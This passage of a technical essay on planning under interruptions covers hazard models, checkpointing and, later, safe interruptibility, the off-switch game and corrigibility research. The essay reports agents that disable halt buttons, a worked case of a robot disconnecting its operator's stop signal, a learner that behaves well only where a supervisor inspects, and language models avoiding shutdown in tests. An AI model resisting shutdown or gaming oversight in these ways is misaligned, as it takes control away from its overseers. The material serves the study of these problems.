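L = −1 + (1 − h)(0.745 × 9.09 + 0.255E)

With a lead of one, the robot can also close the valve immediately, which is worth 5.5. Taking another reading is better only if L is above 5.5, which requires a hazard below 15.6%.

| Hazard | Close at a lead of one | Close at a lead of two |
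|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 6.41 |
| 5% | 4.23 | 5.41 |
| 10% | 3.95 | 4.52 |
| 15% | 3.68 | 3.73 |
| 20% | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| 30% | 2.85 | 1.85 |

Between about 16% and 82%, the robot should therefore close a valve after a single reading and accept a 15% chance that it is the wrong one. Above 82%, it should leave at once, because it would probably never get to use the reading.

A discount factor is no longer enough if the interruption itself does damage. Suppose stopping halfway leaves the machine open and causes a loss of 5. An expected loss of 5h is then subtracted at each later step, and the robot should stop seeking a second reading once the hazard h exceeds 9.3%. The modeller can represent this by adding a state called "interrupted" with its own reward. The same method works if the hazard varies from place to place, because each state can have its own probability of leading to "interrupted".

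### A hazard of unknown size

A robot in an unfamiliar factory may not know whether the power fails every hour or once a year. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows how this uncertainty affects the value of later rewards. The calculation uses a hazard rate λ per unit of time. If the rate is constant and known, the probability of reaching time t without an interruption is e^(−λt).

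If the planner doesn't know λ, it has to average this probability over all the rates it considers possible. Suppose its prior, meaning its belief about λ before the job starts, is an exponential distribution with mean k. The density is then (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which makes low rates more probable than high ones. The average is

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ

= (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ

= (1/k) / (t + 1/k)

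= 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function, which falls more slowly than an exponential at long delays. Psychologists had found that people and animals discount later rewards in roughly this way. Sozou's result gives one possible reason for it.

With k = 0.1, the difference is small at first and then becomes large:

| Time t | Chance of survival, known rate of 0.1 | Chance of survival, unknown rate with mean 0.1 | Estimated rate after surviving to t |
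|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.017 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Survival to time t has probability e^(−λt), so the planner multiplies its prior by that factor, which gives another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + kt). A factory with frequent power cuts would probably have stopped the robot within those 20 steps, so the robot is now more likely to be in one with few, even though the power supply itself hasn't become any safer.

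This learning can change what the valve robot should do. At a known rate of 0.2, the chance of an interruption at each step is 18.1%, so the robot should close the valve after one reading. If the rate is unknown, with an exponential prior of mean 0.2, the chance of an interruption after the first reading is 16.7%, still above the limit of 15.6%. But if the robot isn't interrupted at that step, the chance falls to 14.3% at the next one and keeps falling with each further uninterrupted step. A second reading is then worth 5.75, compared with 5.5 for closing the valve.

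The estimate falls more slowly when the planner is more certain to begin with. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses a gamma distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/β. Surviving for a time t changes that mean to α/(β + t). The exponential prior with k = 0.1 is the case α = 1 and β = 10. With α = 5 and β = 50, the mean is also 0.1, but the prior carries more weight, as if the planner had already seen five interruptions in 50 steps. After 20 steps without an interruption, the estimate falls only to 0.071. The planner's initial probability of surviving that long is 0.19, compared with 0.33 under the exponential prior.

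Hyperbolic discounting is often said to make people inconsistent. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million now, but would wait the extra day if the choice were between 365 and 366 days from now. Someone who planned to wait but changed her mind on day 365 would be reversing her own decision.

A planner that keeps updating its estimate of the hazard doesn't have this problem. With k = 0.1, a reward of 10 now is better than 11.5 in two steps, which is worth 9.58. If both rewards are 20 steps further away, the later one is better, at 3.59 compared with 3.33. If the job is still running at step 20, the estimated rate has fallen to 0.033, so the later reward is worth 10.78 and the planner still prefers to wait. It would switch to the earlier reward only if it ignored the 20 steps without an interruption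 and reset its estimate to 0.1. A program that replans during the job therefore has to carry over its current belief about the hazard.

Fedus and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior in Pathworld, a small artificial problem in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at its end. The hazard on each trip is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. When the agent's prior matched this distribution, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002. With the best single discount factor they tried, the error was 0.566.

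They conclude that hyperbolic discounting is also preferable when the prior is somewhat wrong, but their results support this only weakly. Doubling k gave an error of 0.493, slightly better than the best single discount factor, but halving it gave 0.814, which is worse. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for a discount factor of 0.975. That factor also led to the correct choice of path in the original test, despite its poor estimates. Representing doubt about the hazard therefore helps most clearly when the planner has a good idea of how the hazard varies.

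### Events without a probability

In *A Flexible Approach to Modeling Unpredictable Events in MDPs*, Witwicki, Melo and colleagues (2013) consider a robot that patrols one floor of a research institute in Lisbon. Visitors sometimes need its help, and it can estimate how often from past data. It must also go to the coffee room if a fire breaks out there, but fires are so rare that any probability assigned to them would be arbitrary. Witwicki and colleagues call an event unpredictable if its probability doesn't depend on what the robot does and nobody can estimate it accurately from the current state.

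One remedy is to model the causes of fires, such as faulty wiring, humidity, and whether the coffee machine is on and someone is watching it. This makes the model much larger. The robot also can't see most of these causes, so the problem becomes a POMDP. The causes may also have further causes that are just as hard to model.

A planner can instead leave the causes out of its model and let the probability of a fire depend on what the robot has observed so far. A recent fire, for example, suggests bad wiring, so another fire is more likely. This history provably predicts fires as well as the robot's observations could in the full model, if the hidden causes develop independently of the robot and affect it only through fires. The unknown hazard works the same way, since the time survived contains everything the planner can learn about λ. Because histories grow long, the planner may keep just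 the last few steps and accept some loss of accuracy.

If the probabilities of the causes are uncertain, the modeller gives each a lower and an upper bound. The method uses these bounds to calculate an interval for the probability of a fire. Other parts of the model, such as how reliably the robot moves, keep their exact probabilities.

Sometimes the planner needs only an interval for the hazard. If the valve robot knows only that the hazard is between 2% and 12%, it should seek a lead of two, because that is better across the whole range. But if the interval is 5% to 30%, a lead of two is worth between 1.85 and 5.41, and a lead of one is worth between 2.85 and 4.23. The interval doesn't determine which plan is better, so the robot needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

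The experiments by Witwicki and colleagues show the same limitation. They gave the planner only a range for the chance of a fire at each step, from 0 to 0.7, and set the true value at 0.4. They chose such high values to make differences between the methods visible, and report the same pattern with rarer fires. They computed one policy for the best case and one for the worst. Over 200 simulated trials, these performed about as well as ordinary policies that assumed a probability of 0 or 0.7, so with only one unknown number, planning for the two ends of the range was enough. In another test, a fixed number of fires broke out at random times. When there were only three, the ordinary policies no longer matched the best-case and worst-case policies, but Witwicki and colleagues suspect that their simplified treatment of history caused this difference.

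A more radical approach is to use no probabilities. CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture, is a planning and control system for tasks in which some failures are catastrophic. *Planning for Murphy's Law* (Musliner and Krebsbach, 1996) summarises its working assumption as "Anything bad that can happen will happen, at the worst possible time." If an action can have several results, CIRCA must find a safe response to each. It searches all the states that its own actions, outside events and the passage of time can produce. If it can't avoid a catastrophic state by one route, it backtracks and tries another.

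CIRCA also plans for worst-case timing, in which its own actions take as long as possible and dangerous outside processes finish as early as possible. Suppose a pipe can burst as soon as 12 seconds after the pressure starts to rise, and closing a valve can take up to 8 seconds. The pressure may start to rise just after the robot checks the gauge, so the robot must check it again within 4 seconds. If closing the valve could take 13 seconds, no checking schedule would be safe, even if closing it usually took 3 seconds.

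This approach guarantees safety as long as the model includes everything that can go wrong. One part of CIRCA carries out a schedule of such reactions, which keeps the system safe for as long as another part takes to work out the next schedule. Musliner and Krebsbach report that CIRCA flew a simulated aircraft through take-off, navigation and landing, and recovered when control actions failed.

In return, CIRCA gives up the ability to compare risks. It treats a one-in-a-million catastrophe the same as a likely one, so it rejects any plan that could lead to either, even if the plan is otherwise excellent. It also can't tell which of two safe plans is more likely to reach the goal. Researchers at the University of Michigan were already adding simple probabilities for cases where the system lacked the resources to prepare for everything. CIRCA also had no way to handle states that its sensors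 couldn't tell apart, so it could not have solved the valve robot's problem of not knowing which valve is leaking.

### Actions that take time

All these calculations assume that an action takes one step and that interruptions fall between steps. But turning a stiff handle may take a minute, and the power can fail partway through. A planner that checks the power only before starting will overestimate the chance of success. If turning the handle takes five steps and the power fails with probability 0.02 at each, the robot finishes only about 90% of the time.

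In *Constructing Belief Networks to Evaluate Plans*, Lehner, Elsaesser and Musman (1994) call a requirement of this kind a "during condition". It must stay true while an action is under way for the action to have its effect. They also allow "during effects", which occur before the action ends. Their planning system needs both because it coordinates several agents whose actions overlap. For example, one robot may have to hold a pipe steady while another turns the handle.

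To find a plan's chance of success, the system builds a belief network, a diagram that links each variable to the others its probabilities depend on. It puts the starts and ends of all actions in one order that the plan allows, then attaches each during condition to every point between its action's start and end. Uncertain durations make this harder. If one action takes 2 or 4 minutes and another takes 1 or 6, either may finish first, so the network needs separate entries for the two orders. The number of entries grows quickly in plans with many overlapping actions.

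A semi-Markov decision process is a more general model in which actions take varying amounts of time. For each action and starting state, it gives the expected reward along the way and the joint probabilities of where the action will end and how long it will take. If an action earns r, takes k steps and ends in state s′, the equation for the value of a state becomes

V(s) = max over actions of the expected value of [ r + γᵏV(s′) ]

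With a constant hazard, γᵏ is the probability that a k-step action finishes without interruption. The modeller needs the full distribution of k, not just its average. At a hazard of 10% per step, an action that always takes five steps finishes 59% of the time. One that takes two or eight steps with equal probability also averages five, but finishes 62% of the time.

Some versions of this model let outside events occur at any moment. The modeller must then specify how long each kind of event takes to arrive, and Witwicki and colleagues object that there may not be enough data to do this for rare events.

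Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, showed how to build such long actions from single steps. An "option" consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A robot might have an option for docking with its charger, which it can start only when the charger is in sight. An option can also stop after a fixed time if its stopping rule depends on how long it has been running. If the planner always lets options finish, the result is a semi-Markov decision process.

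Letting an option run to its end can be wasteful. Suppose the robot reaches state s while executing option o. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with o and then following the overall policy, and let V(s) be the value of stopping now and choosing again under the overall policy. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the planner stops options early only where V(s) is greater than Q(s, o), the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. It is strictly better from any state that has some chance of leading to such an early stop.

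The proof starts with a single early stop. The robot's expected return is then V(s) instead of Q(s, o), and it stopped only because V(s) was greater. After that, it follows the old policy, so it can't be worse off. The same argument applies to every later stop.

In one example, a robot crosses an open area using options that each lead straight to one of seven landmarks. If it goes all the way to each landmark, it needs 600 steps. If it may stop early and head for the next landmark, it cuts the corners and needs 474. The shortest possible route takes 425, but finding it would require planning every small movement. The robot cuts corners using values from the original plan, so the improvement takes very little extra computation.

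The result holds only if the values are correct and switching carries no penalty. If abandoning a half-finished task means doing it again later, V(s) has to account for the repeated work. *Engagement Process* (2026) includes hand-written rules for this in a task where a patrolling agent must respond to alarms. The agent responds freely while walking, because it has no work to lose. If it is busy, it finishes first when it can still reach the alarm in time. Otherwise, it considers how urgent the alarm is and how much of the work is done, and compares the loss from breaking off with the net value of dealing with the alarm.

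The planner can also save computation by reconsidering less often. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research on building long actions from short ones, describes planners that check every k steps whether to stop the current option. Checking at every step catches every chance to improve but takes the most computation. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends early stopping to tasks that never end, where the planner maximises its average reward per step.

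The theorem covers stops that the planner chooses, but it also helps show when a stop forced from outside does harm. A forced stop makes the robot no worse off if the robot has lost nothing, can choose again immediately, and can restart the same option from where it is. The harm comes from the time the interruption takes and from any progress it destroys.

### Saving progress

Suppose a job takes ten steps, there is a 10% chance of an interruption at each step, and every interruption forces the robot to start again from the beginning. Let Tₙ be the average number of steps it takes to complete n steps in a row. The robot first needs Tₙ₋₁ steps to complete n − 1 in a row, and then takes one more. With probability h, an interruption ruins that step and the robot has to start again, so

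Tₙ = Tₙ₋₁ + 1 + hTₙ

The solution is Tₙ = [(1 − h)⁻ⁿ − 1]/h. With h = 0.1 and n = 10, the job takes 18.7 steps on average.

Now let the robot save its progress after five steps. Saving takes one step, and an interruption can ruin that step too. The robot must therefore complete six steps in a row, which takes 8.8 on average, and then another five, which takes 6.9. The total is 15.8. Whether saving is worthwhile depends on the hazard:

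| Hazard per step | No save | One save | Two saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.2 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| 4% | 12.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 18.7 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| 20% | 41.6 | 24.3 | 21.6 |

When the interruption rate is below about 4%, a save takes more time than it recovers. At 10%, the first save is worth almost three steps, and a second adds almost nothing.

Saving matters even more if the hazard is unknown. Under the earlier exponential prior with a mean rate of 0.1, the average length of the ten-step job without a save is infinite, because the hazard has a small probability of being so high that the robot would keep restarting almost forever. With one save, the average is 17.4 steps. A planner that used only the mean rate would miss this difference.

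*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can return to a task after an interruption. The agents navigate simulated indoor spaces to reach a list of targets in order. Partway through, a more urgent task arrives. The agent reaches its current target, does the urgent task and then continues to the next target on its list, starting from wherever the urgent task ended. Some tests contain two separate interruptions, and in others the second arrives during the first.

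An agent's overall success rate can be a poor guide to how well it resumes after an interruption. In one set of tests with a single interruption, the paper's system reached 51.7% of all targets and an older system, MTU3D, reached 49.6%. But MTU3D did better on the first target after the interruption, reaching 56.1% against 49.0%. A second interruption did not always make resuming harder. The paper's system resumed less well after the second interruption than after the first in two of the three sets of tests, but in the third its success rate rose from 44% to 66%.

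These tests cover only mild interruptions, which always come between two targets, so the agent never loses a half-finished task. When it resumes, it receives the instruction for its next target again. Other recent work covers some of the missing cases. The household planner in *Anticipate & Act* (2025) can undo some of its actions when a user interrupts, but not others, such as cutting fruit. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) models how long an interruption lasts with a probability that the drone regains control after a given number of steps. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), Zou, Miao and colleagues interrupt agents at set points during web tasks with messages that change the request itself, which may make some of an agent's saved progress useless.

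## Interruptions that the agent's own conduct can bring about or avoid

The robot could not change the chance of a power cut or a fire. But people usually halt a robot because of where it is or what it is doing, so its choices affect the chance of a halt. A planner that models this correctly treats a halt like any other outcome, so it has a reason to avoid halts that lower its expected reward and to bring about halts that raise it.

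Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching its goal. The direct route goes through a corridor where an operator halts it half the time, and it earns nothing if halted. A detour avoids the corridor but reduces the reward by 3.

| Planner's model | Value of direct route | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the halts | 5 | 7 |
| Leaves them out | 10 | 7 |

The planner with the accurate model takes the detour, as it would whenever the chance of a halt exceeded 30%. The planner that leaves halts out of its model takes the direct route.

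Whether the detour is a problem depends on facts that the reward leaves out, such as why the operator halts the robot. If she does it to keep the robot from bumping into people, she will probably be glad that it goes another way. But the 3 might instead be the penalty for walking to a button that disables the halt. The planner makes the same calculation in both cases.

The valve robot can face the same choice. With a 10% chance of an interruption at every action after the first, its job was worth 4.52 instead of 6.41. If it could disconnect the operator's stop signal beforehand for a penalty of 1, the job would be worth 5.41. Disconnecting the signal increases the job's value whenever the chance of interruption per action is above about 5%.

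A planner can also have a reason to seek a halt. If the designer gives the delivery robot a reward of 12 after every halt to make up for lost work, the direct route through the corridor has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11. The planner would then choose it even if the detour carried no penalty.

### Actions that someone else can change

A reinforcement learning program, which improves its policy by trying actions and receiving rewards, may pick up these habits even if no one gives it a model of the operator. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines what such programs learn when someone sometimes overrides their actions.

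The Modified-Action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. P_A is the probability that an agent with policy π performs action a in state s. Without interference, it equals the policy's own probability of choosing a. In the corridor, the policy always chooses "continue", but P_A gives "continue" and "stop" a probability of 0.5 each.

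When the valve robot's handle jammed, the modeller treated the failure as an outcome of the attempted action. A MAMDP instead changes the action itself, and the change can depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might run the policy in a simulator and let the real robot act only if the simulated robot behaves well. Ordinary transition probabilities can't express this because they depend only on the current state and action.

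Langlois and Everitt distinguish two reasons an agent may have to avoid such changes. An "adversarial state incentive" is a reason to head for states where others interfere less, as the delivery robot does by taking the detour. An "adversarial policy incentive" is a reason to adjust the policy itself so that it doesn't trigger interference.

### Why some algorithms ignore halts

Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′. To value s′, they need to assume something about the next action a′, and here they differ:

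- Q-learning assumes the best action, so its target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).
- Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually performs next, even if someone else imposed it.

The last two are versions of one algorithm, Sarsa, and are identical if nobody interferes. Evolution strategies don't use such a table. They try slightly different policies and move towards those that earn the most in total.

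In the corridor, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning values the corridor at 10 because continuing is the best action there. Virtual Sarsa also reaches 10 once its policy has settled on continuing, so both take the direct route. Empirical Sarsa averages over what the robot actually does, values the corridor at 5, and takes the detour. Evolution strategies also take the detour, because policies that do so earn more. Q-learning correctly learns what continuing and stopping lead to, but its value for the corridor doesn't account for how often the operator makes the robot stop.

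Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without interference if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one, so it has only the state incentive. In some problems it has no stable solution to converge to. Evolution strategies have both incentives.

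One of their experiments shows all three patterns. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, at a cost of 3. In all 100 training runs, each algorithm reached the same policy every time:

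| Algorithm | Chosen task | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of a switch. An honest agent that chose the real task and completed it would average 1.8. The highest-scoring agent behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents may be the best ones to have, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

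### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had already defined what it means for learning to be unaffected by interruptions. In the paper's example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owner. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so carrying boxes earns only 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay inside and sort. The owner's interruptions have changed the robot's task, though she didn't intend them to.

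Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. A designer specifies when interruptions should occur, what the agent does during them, and the probability θ that the agent obeys an interruption signal. A learning method is safely interruptible if the difference in value between its policy and the policy that would be best without further interruptions shrinks to zero over time. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any imposed behaviour, while θ rises to 1.

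During learning, θ, the probability that the robot obeys a stop signal, has to stay below 1, because if the operator always stops the robot at the same place, it never learns what lies beyond. One schedule that works sets θ to 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot ignores 10% of stop signals after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000, which is a serious drawback for an emergency button. A smaller c makes the robot ignore fewer signals but slows its exploration.

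Q-learning is safely interruptible if the problem has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it keeps exploring everything while increasingly relying on its best estimates. Ordinary Sarsa is not, because it learns the value of the interrupted policy. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, a rule Langlois and Everitt later called Virtual Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result, in which the difference in value vanishes only on average, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. No computer could run that agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must resist interruption.

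In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested two learning programs in a small grid. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its path to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends, which happens after at most 100 steps. The agent can disable this interruption by taking a longer path over a button. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, a more elaborate form of Q-learning, did not.

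Rainbow's result depended on which action the program recorded after an interruption. When the interruption changed the agent's move from "left" to "up", Leike and colleagues had to make the program record "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left fails half the time on that tile, and the interruption would have become part of its model of the world.

In another grid, an agent does worse if it ignores changes to its actions. A flask of whisky is worth 5, but an agent that drinks it makes random moves 90% of the time and has trouble reaching a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the next position as if it could still walk straight to the coin. With a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the flask.

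Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests on slightly altered grids. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed the button to disable the interruption and avoided the whisky. Some individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies at the button, probably because of how Langlois and Everitt set its learning rate. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they learn from their current policy, but this explanation is wrong because Virtual Sarsa does so and still ignores interruptions.

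### When a halt carries information

An operator may halt a robot because she knows something it doesn't. In that case, a robot with an accurate model of her has a reason to let her decide. Safe interruptibility instead treats her halts as noise to filter out of the learning process.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In this game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to allow the action. The robot and the person want the same thing, but only the person knows the action's value u. The expected value is E[u] if the robot acts and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits, the person allows the action only when u is positive, so the expected value is E[max(u, 0)], which is at least as high as for either other option.

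Suppose the robot believes there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The expected value of acting is then 2, of switching off 0, and of waiting for the person's decision 6. The person's decision is valuable for the same reason that one of the valve robot's readings is.

This argument is weaker if she makes mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let e be the probability that she decides wrongly. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if she is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 60% sure should wait if she errs less than 40% of the time. One that is 95% sure should wait only if she errs less than 5% of the time, and one that is completely sure has no reason to wait if she ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem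 as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

The robot also needs an accurate estimate of how often she errs. If she errs 5% of the time but the robot's model says 45%, a robot that is 60% sure of its action will act without waiting for her. Its expected payoff is then 2, although waiting would be worth 5.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noticed. If the robot can learn what she knows in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

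The calculation also assumes that asking has no downside. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use human checks if people have time for only a few, and it doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each side its own incomplete observations and find that deferring to the person can then be a mistake, even if both sides are rational and share the same goal.

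In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
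| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 faces an even chance of 3 or −5 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or 5 and agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only if the code is modern. When asked, the person still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

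The assistant gains by acting alone because it knows that legacy code does little harm on either version. When the assistant asks her, she can also infer that the code is modern, since under this plan it asks only when the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between those extremes, giving her more information can reduce how often the assistant should defer. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if she can see only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, the assistant should run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 1.33. Her better information lets them divide the decisions more effectively, which in this case means the assistant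 asks less. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a limited number of messages, can also reduce how often it should defer.

If the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In the first example, it only needs to say whether the code is legacy or modern. The person then makes the right choice in all four cases, and the average is 2.

These games last a single round, and both sides share one payoff function. Garber and colleagues warn that such a function may not capture everything the person cares about. If it doesn't, the plan that scores 1.75 may not be better for her than the plan that scores 1, and an assistant that acts without asking takes away her chance to notice.

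### An accurate model or indifferent conduct

A designer can give a robot an accurate model of interruptions or keep the prospect of interruption from affecting how it acts, but pursuing either aim makes the other harder to achieve.

A robot with an accurate model of interruptions can prepare for them, for example by saving its progress. A robot that plans as if nothing will interrupt it never saves, because saving seems to bring no benefit. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The robot should prepare its work for the shutdown without resisting it, which they suggest may need a completely different solution.

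If the robot is indifferent to interruptions, the operator can step in as often as she likes without the robot learning to avoid her. However, the delivery robot then averages 5 instead of 7, and it will keep entering the same corridor.

The designer can limit this drawback by choosing which events the robot ignores. Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm could pass both grid tests if the designer treated the operator's override as a change to the robot's action, but the whisky's effect as part of how the world works. This is possible only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

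Another approach keeps the true probabilities and changes the rewards. If a halted delivery robot receives the reward of 10 it would have earned, the direct route is worth 10 whether or not the operator intervenes. If the reward for being halted is below 4, the robot still takes the detour, and if it is above 10, the robot starts to prefer being halted. A robot that receives the full 10 also has no reason to protect its work from a halt, or to repair a broken stop button if doing so would reduce its reward at all.

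A theorem by Elliott Thornley explains why the problem keeps coming back. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) states it for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Suppose the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead by working backward, and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Unless it values the prospects with and without a press exactly equally, it will interfere, preventing the press if it prefers what happens without one and causing the press if it prefers what happens after one.

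One solution is to include the interference itself in the agent's objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. Deferring is weighted so heavily that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait, which requires the task score to have an upper limit. Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits in a version of the partially observable off-switch game, whatever each side knows. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) aims for a similar result by converting any given goal into one that leads the agent to accept shutdown. This avoids the off-switch game's requirement that the agent already want what people want.

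In the file-deletion example, an assistant that always waits gets 1 instead of 1.75 if it can't report the kind of code, and loses nothing if it can. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since Nayebi shows that an agent can satisfy the conditions for accepting correction and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he assumes that the person stops the agent whenever she expects acting to be worse than stopping, and that stopping at once does no harm on average.

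Thorstad argues that such solutions carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that the evidence doesn't yet show whether this loss is justified. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. In the most comprehensive test he found, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

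Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered. The delivery robot's reward likewise gives it no reason to treat a shutdown as important. Thorstad adds that continuing was harmless in the test, so the test can't show what a system would do if continuing were dangerous. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down, and also when the instructions gave a reason for the shutdown.

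## Planning when several models could be the right one

In the off-switch game, the robot earned less than half of what it could have because its estimate of the operator's error rate was wrong. Model builders usually know that some of their numbers are guesses. They can include this doubt in the planning problem by giving the planner a model set, a collection of models that might each be the true one.

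A modeller can give each model a probability, list the models without probabilities, or let the uncertain numbers take any value within a range. These approaches lead to different rules for choosing a plan, and the rules can select different plans even in a small problem.

### One robot, two possible sensors

Suppose the valve robot's sensor comes from one of two batches. Sensors from the good batch name the leaking valve 85% of the time, and those from the bad batch only 60%. The robot doesn't know which it has. Consider three plans:

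| Plan | Good sensor | Bad sensor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read until one valve leads by two, then close it | 6.41 | −3.08 | 3.08 |
| Take two readings, close if they agree, otherwise leave | 4.78 | −1.60 | 1.63 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 | 6.41 |

With the bad sensor, the lead-of-two plan takes 3.85 readings on average and still closes the wrong valve 31% of the time.

Robust planning chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models in the set. Here the bad sensor is the worst case for both plans that use readings, so the robot should leave. No other plan would do better, because no plan is worth more than 0 with a 60% sensor.

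Another rule, minimax regret, selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret under a model is how much less it earns than the best available plan under that model. The two-reading plan earns 1.63 less than the lead-of-two plan if the sensor is good, and 1.60 less than leaving if it is bad. Its largest regret is therefore 1.63, the lowest of the three plans, so the rule selects it.

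A Bayesian gives each model a probability and maximises expected value. If c is the probability that the sensor is good, the lead-of-two plan is worth 6.41c − 3.08(1 − c) and the two-reading plan is worth 4.78c − 1.60(1 − c). The Bayesian leaves if c is below about 25%, takes the two-reading plan if c is between there and about 47%, and takes the lead-of-two plan if c is higher.

The worst-case and regret rules also settle the choice left open when the hazard could be anywhere between 5% and 30%. The worst-case rule selects closing at a lead of one, which is worth at least 2.85, compared with at least 1.85 for a lead of two. Minimax regret selects a lead of two, because its largest regret is 1.00, compared with 1.18 for a lead of one.

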